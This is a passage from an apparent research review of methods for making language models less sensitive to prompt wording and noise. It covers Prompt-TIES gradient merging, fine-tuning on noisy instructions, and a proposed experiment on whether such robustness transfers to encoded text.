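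Sadrieh trained models to be less sensitive to wording. The training data covered 48 datasets, most with several human-written templates that put the same example in different words. Each version of an example produces a gradient, a list of the adjustments to the model's parameters that would improve its answer to that version. Ordinary training averages these gradients, but for 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two templates produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

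One of Sadrieh's methods, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments from each template. Then, for each parameter, it finds the direction with the greater total and averages only the adjustments in that direction:

merged adjustment = average of the gₗ whose sign matches that of Σ gₗ,

where gₗ is the adjustment that template l calls for. Suppose three templates give 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2 for one parameter, and all three survive the first step. Ordinary training uses their average, 0.3. Prompt-TIES ignores the −0.2 and uses 0.55. A second method, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random in the first step instead of choosing the smallest.

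Sadrieh tested the models on 11 datasets whose tasks and templates were not used in training. The main measure was how much a model's score on a question varied between templates, counting only questions that the model solved with at least one template. In the two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the new methods roughly halved this variation compared with the other training methods. The new methods were also the most accurate in the Qwen model, but accuracy fell somewhat in the Llama model.

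The gain therefore carried over to new tasks and new wordings. The test templates differed only in wording and structure, so the experiment does not show whether it would also carry over to typos, padding or encodings. The gain did not extend to two larger models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained those models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and suggests that the merging method does not suit LoRA.

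Even for differences in wording, the new methods helped mainly where the best template varied from question to question. They did little to narrow the overall gap between the best and worst templates, and they were not the most stable methods on HellaSwag, where a few templates are bad for almost every question. More stable answers were also not always correct. After training with Prompt-TIES, Llama-3.2-1B gave one consistent answer to each of four out of six especially unstable questions, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

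Sadrieh also tested an older method, which penalises a model for giving different probabilities to its answers when the wording changes. This method transferred less reliably to unseen tasks. On new examples of the training tasks, it performed about as well as another established method. On unseen tasks, it was the best method for Llama-3.1-8B, but for both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. If a model can learn consistency on some tasks without becoming consistent on others, there is little reason to assume that training on paraphrases will protect it from ciphers.

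Training on noisy prompts has had smaller effects. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on about 123,000 instructions. They damaged from 0% to 100% of the instructions, using six kinds of noise: misspelled words, shuffled words, inserted words, replaced words, deleted words and deleted function words. On MMLU with every test prompt damaged, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 68.9% after training on clean instructions and 69.2% after training on damaged ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.7% and 61.2%, respectively.

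The difference was larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With every prompt damaged, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% after training with half of the instructions damaged. But it had scored 54.9% before training. Damaging the training instructions thus seems to have prevented the loss that clean training caused, without making the model more robust than it was at the start.

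Alajrami and colleagues trained on a mix of all six kinds of noise and tested on the same six, so we can't tell from these scores whether training on one kind helps with another. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) came closer to testing this by training separate programming models on changes to characters, words or sentences. However, it tested each of these models only on unchanged prompts and on prompts changed at the level that model was trained on.

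A full test would train one copy of a model on examples with only typos added and another on the same examples without typos, then compare the two on typos, padding, paraphrases and encoded text. The answers would need to be easy to score, so that learning the reply format would not be mistaken for robustness. If the first copy did better only on typos, it would have learned to correct spelling. If it also did better on encoded text, and both copies did equally well on clean questions, that would be much stronger evidence of a general ability to cope with obfuscation.
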